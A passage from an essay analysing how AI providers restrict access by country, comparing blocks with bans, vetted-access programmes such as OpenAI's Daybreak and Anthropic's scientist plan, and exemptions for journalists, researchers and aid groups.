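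A provider can also combine a block with bans. In the example, this would stop about 10 misusers, compared with 6 for bans alone, so adding the block would stop roughly 4 more misusers but shut out 700,000 people. The many innocent VPN users would reduce that gain by making misusers harder to catch. They would cancel it only if the share of misusers caught fell from 30% to below 6%, which seems unlikely.

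With **vetted access**, the provider gives everyone the general model but checks people before letting them use it for dangerous work. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend software. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes several levels of access. Verified users get fewer refusals on security work, and those at the highest level can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can analyse compiled programs without their source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what models can do to checking who uses them.

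OpenAI may limit these models where it can't see who is using them or why, for example when customers connect through another company's platform or arrange for OpenAI to keep no record of their conversations. The research platform that kept sending virology requests to Claude had used both arrangements.

The programme for businesses and professionals is now called Daybreak. By August it had Blue and Red tiers and a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved users (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks applicants about their organisation, how they plan to use the models and whether they work for a government. It says the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". For example, North Korean remote workers with stolen identities might pass them.

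Vetting also favours people who work for recognised institutions. An independent researcher in Nairobi may be as good at finding bugs as a bank's security team, but has less paperwork to prove it. To reduce this disadvantage, OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support in the United States and abroad (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*).

Later that month OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government, whose cyber response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. OpenAI had once refused service to all of Ukraine, but was now offering the government stronger tools than ordinary customers could get. People in countries that OpenAI doesn't support presumably can't apply, since Daybreak builds on ordinary access.

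Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers a plan to principal investigators, who head research groups, at universities and nonprofit institutes. Once Anthropic has verified an investigator, she can vouch for the rest of her laboratory and add them to the plan. This takes much less work than checking each scientist, but the plan shuts out researchers at companies. Anthropic treats biology and chemistry separately because they carry the greatest risk.

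**Exemptions.** A provider could keep its block but let in journalists, researchers and aid groups. Anthropic's regional rules, as Meduza summarises them, include no such exemption. In the example, exemptions would restore access to only about 3,000 of the 700,000 people shut out, since some of those who qualify already had access despite the block. But these people may need access more than most, and their work can benefit many others, as when a relief agency translates medical instructions.

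Aid groups would be the easiest to exempt. There are few of them, many have headquarters in permitted countries, and a provider could approve each one with all its staff, as Commerce did for American institutions in June. Researchers are harder, because the scientists sending virology requests to Claude really were researchers. Journalists are harder still, because Iran's state propagandists could truthfully apply as journalists, while an independent reporter might be afraid to send her documents to an American company in case her government found out. A press-freedom organisation abroad could vouch for her without giving the provider her name.

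### Where a country block still wins

In an embargoed country, the law bars a provider from weighing one group's access against harm from another without a licence. Elsewhere, the case for a country rule is strongest where the state can compel every firm under its control, which was one of the reasons Anthropic gave for its ownership rule. Banning firms for misconduct doesn't work there, because a firm can follow every rule for a year and then have to hand everything over to the state. Vetting doesn't work either, because a firm's honest answer about its intentions doesn't bind its government. In the formula, M should therefore include every firm the state can compel.

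A large firm may also be easier to keep out than a lone hacker, because it needs contracts, invoices and high volumes of use, and its own lawyers may refuse to break the rules, though ByteDance and Ant Group reportedly evaded them. This argument supports a rule about companies but doesn't justify refusing a student in Chengdu, because the state gains little by compelling her to hand over her essays.

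A country block is also reasonable when L is very small, as it is for the Canadian bank, which could help its few travelling customers by telephone, or for a shop that doesn't deliver to the country. Without a short block, a website under heavy attack may go down for everyone, including people in the blocked country. L is rarely that small for a general-purpose AI model, because nearly anyone with an internet connection could use one.

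Finally, a block can give defenders time to repair their systems when a new capability has no substitute. If only one company's model can carry out a complex attack, s is close to zero, and a block can delay attackers by a few months. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as this kind of preparation period. Vetted access to the dangerous capability would give defenders the same time while letting them use the model everywhere, so a country block is better only when a provider can't separate that capability from the rest of the model. In either case the provider should set an end date, about four to eight months away based on that lag.
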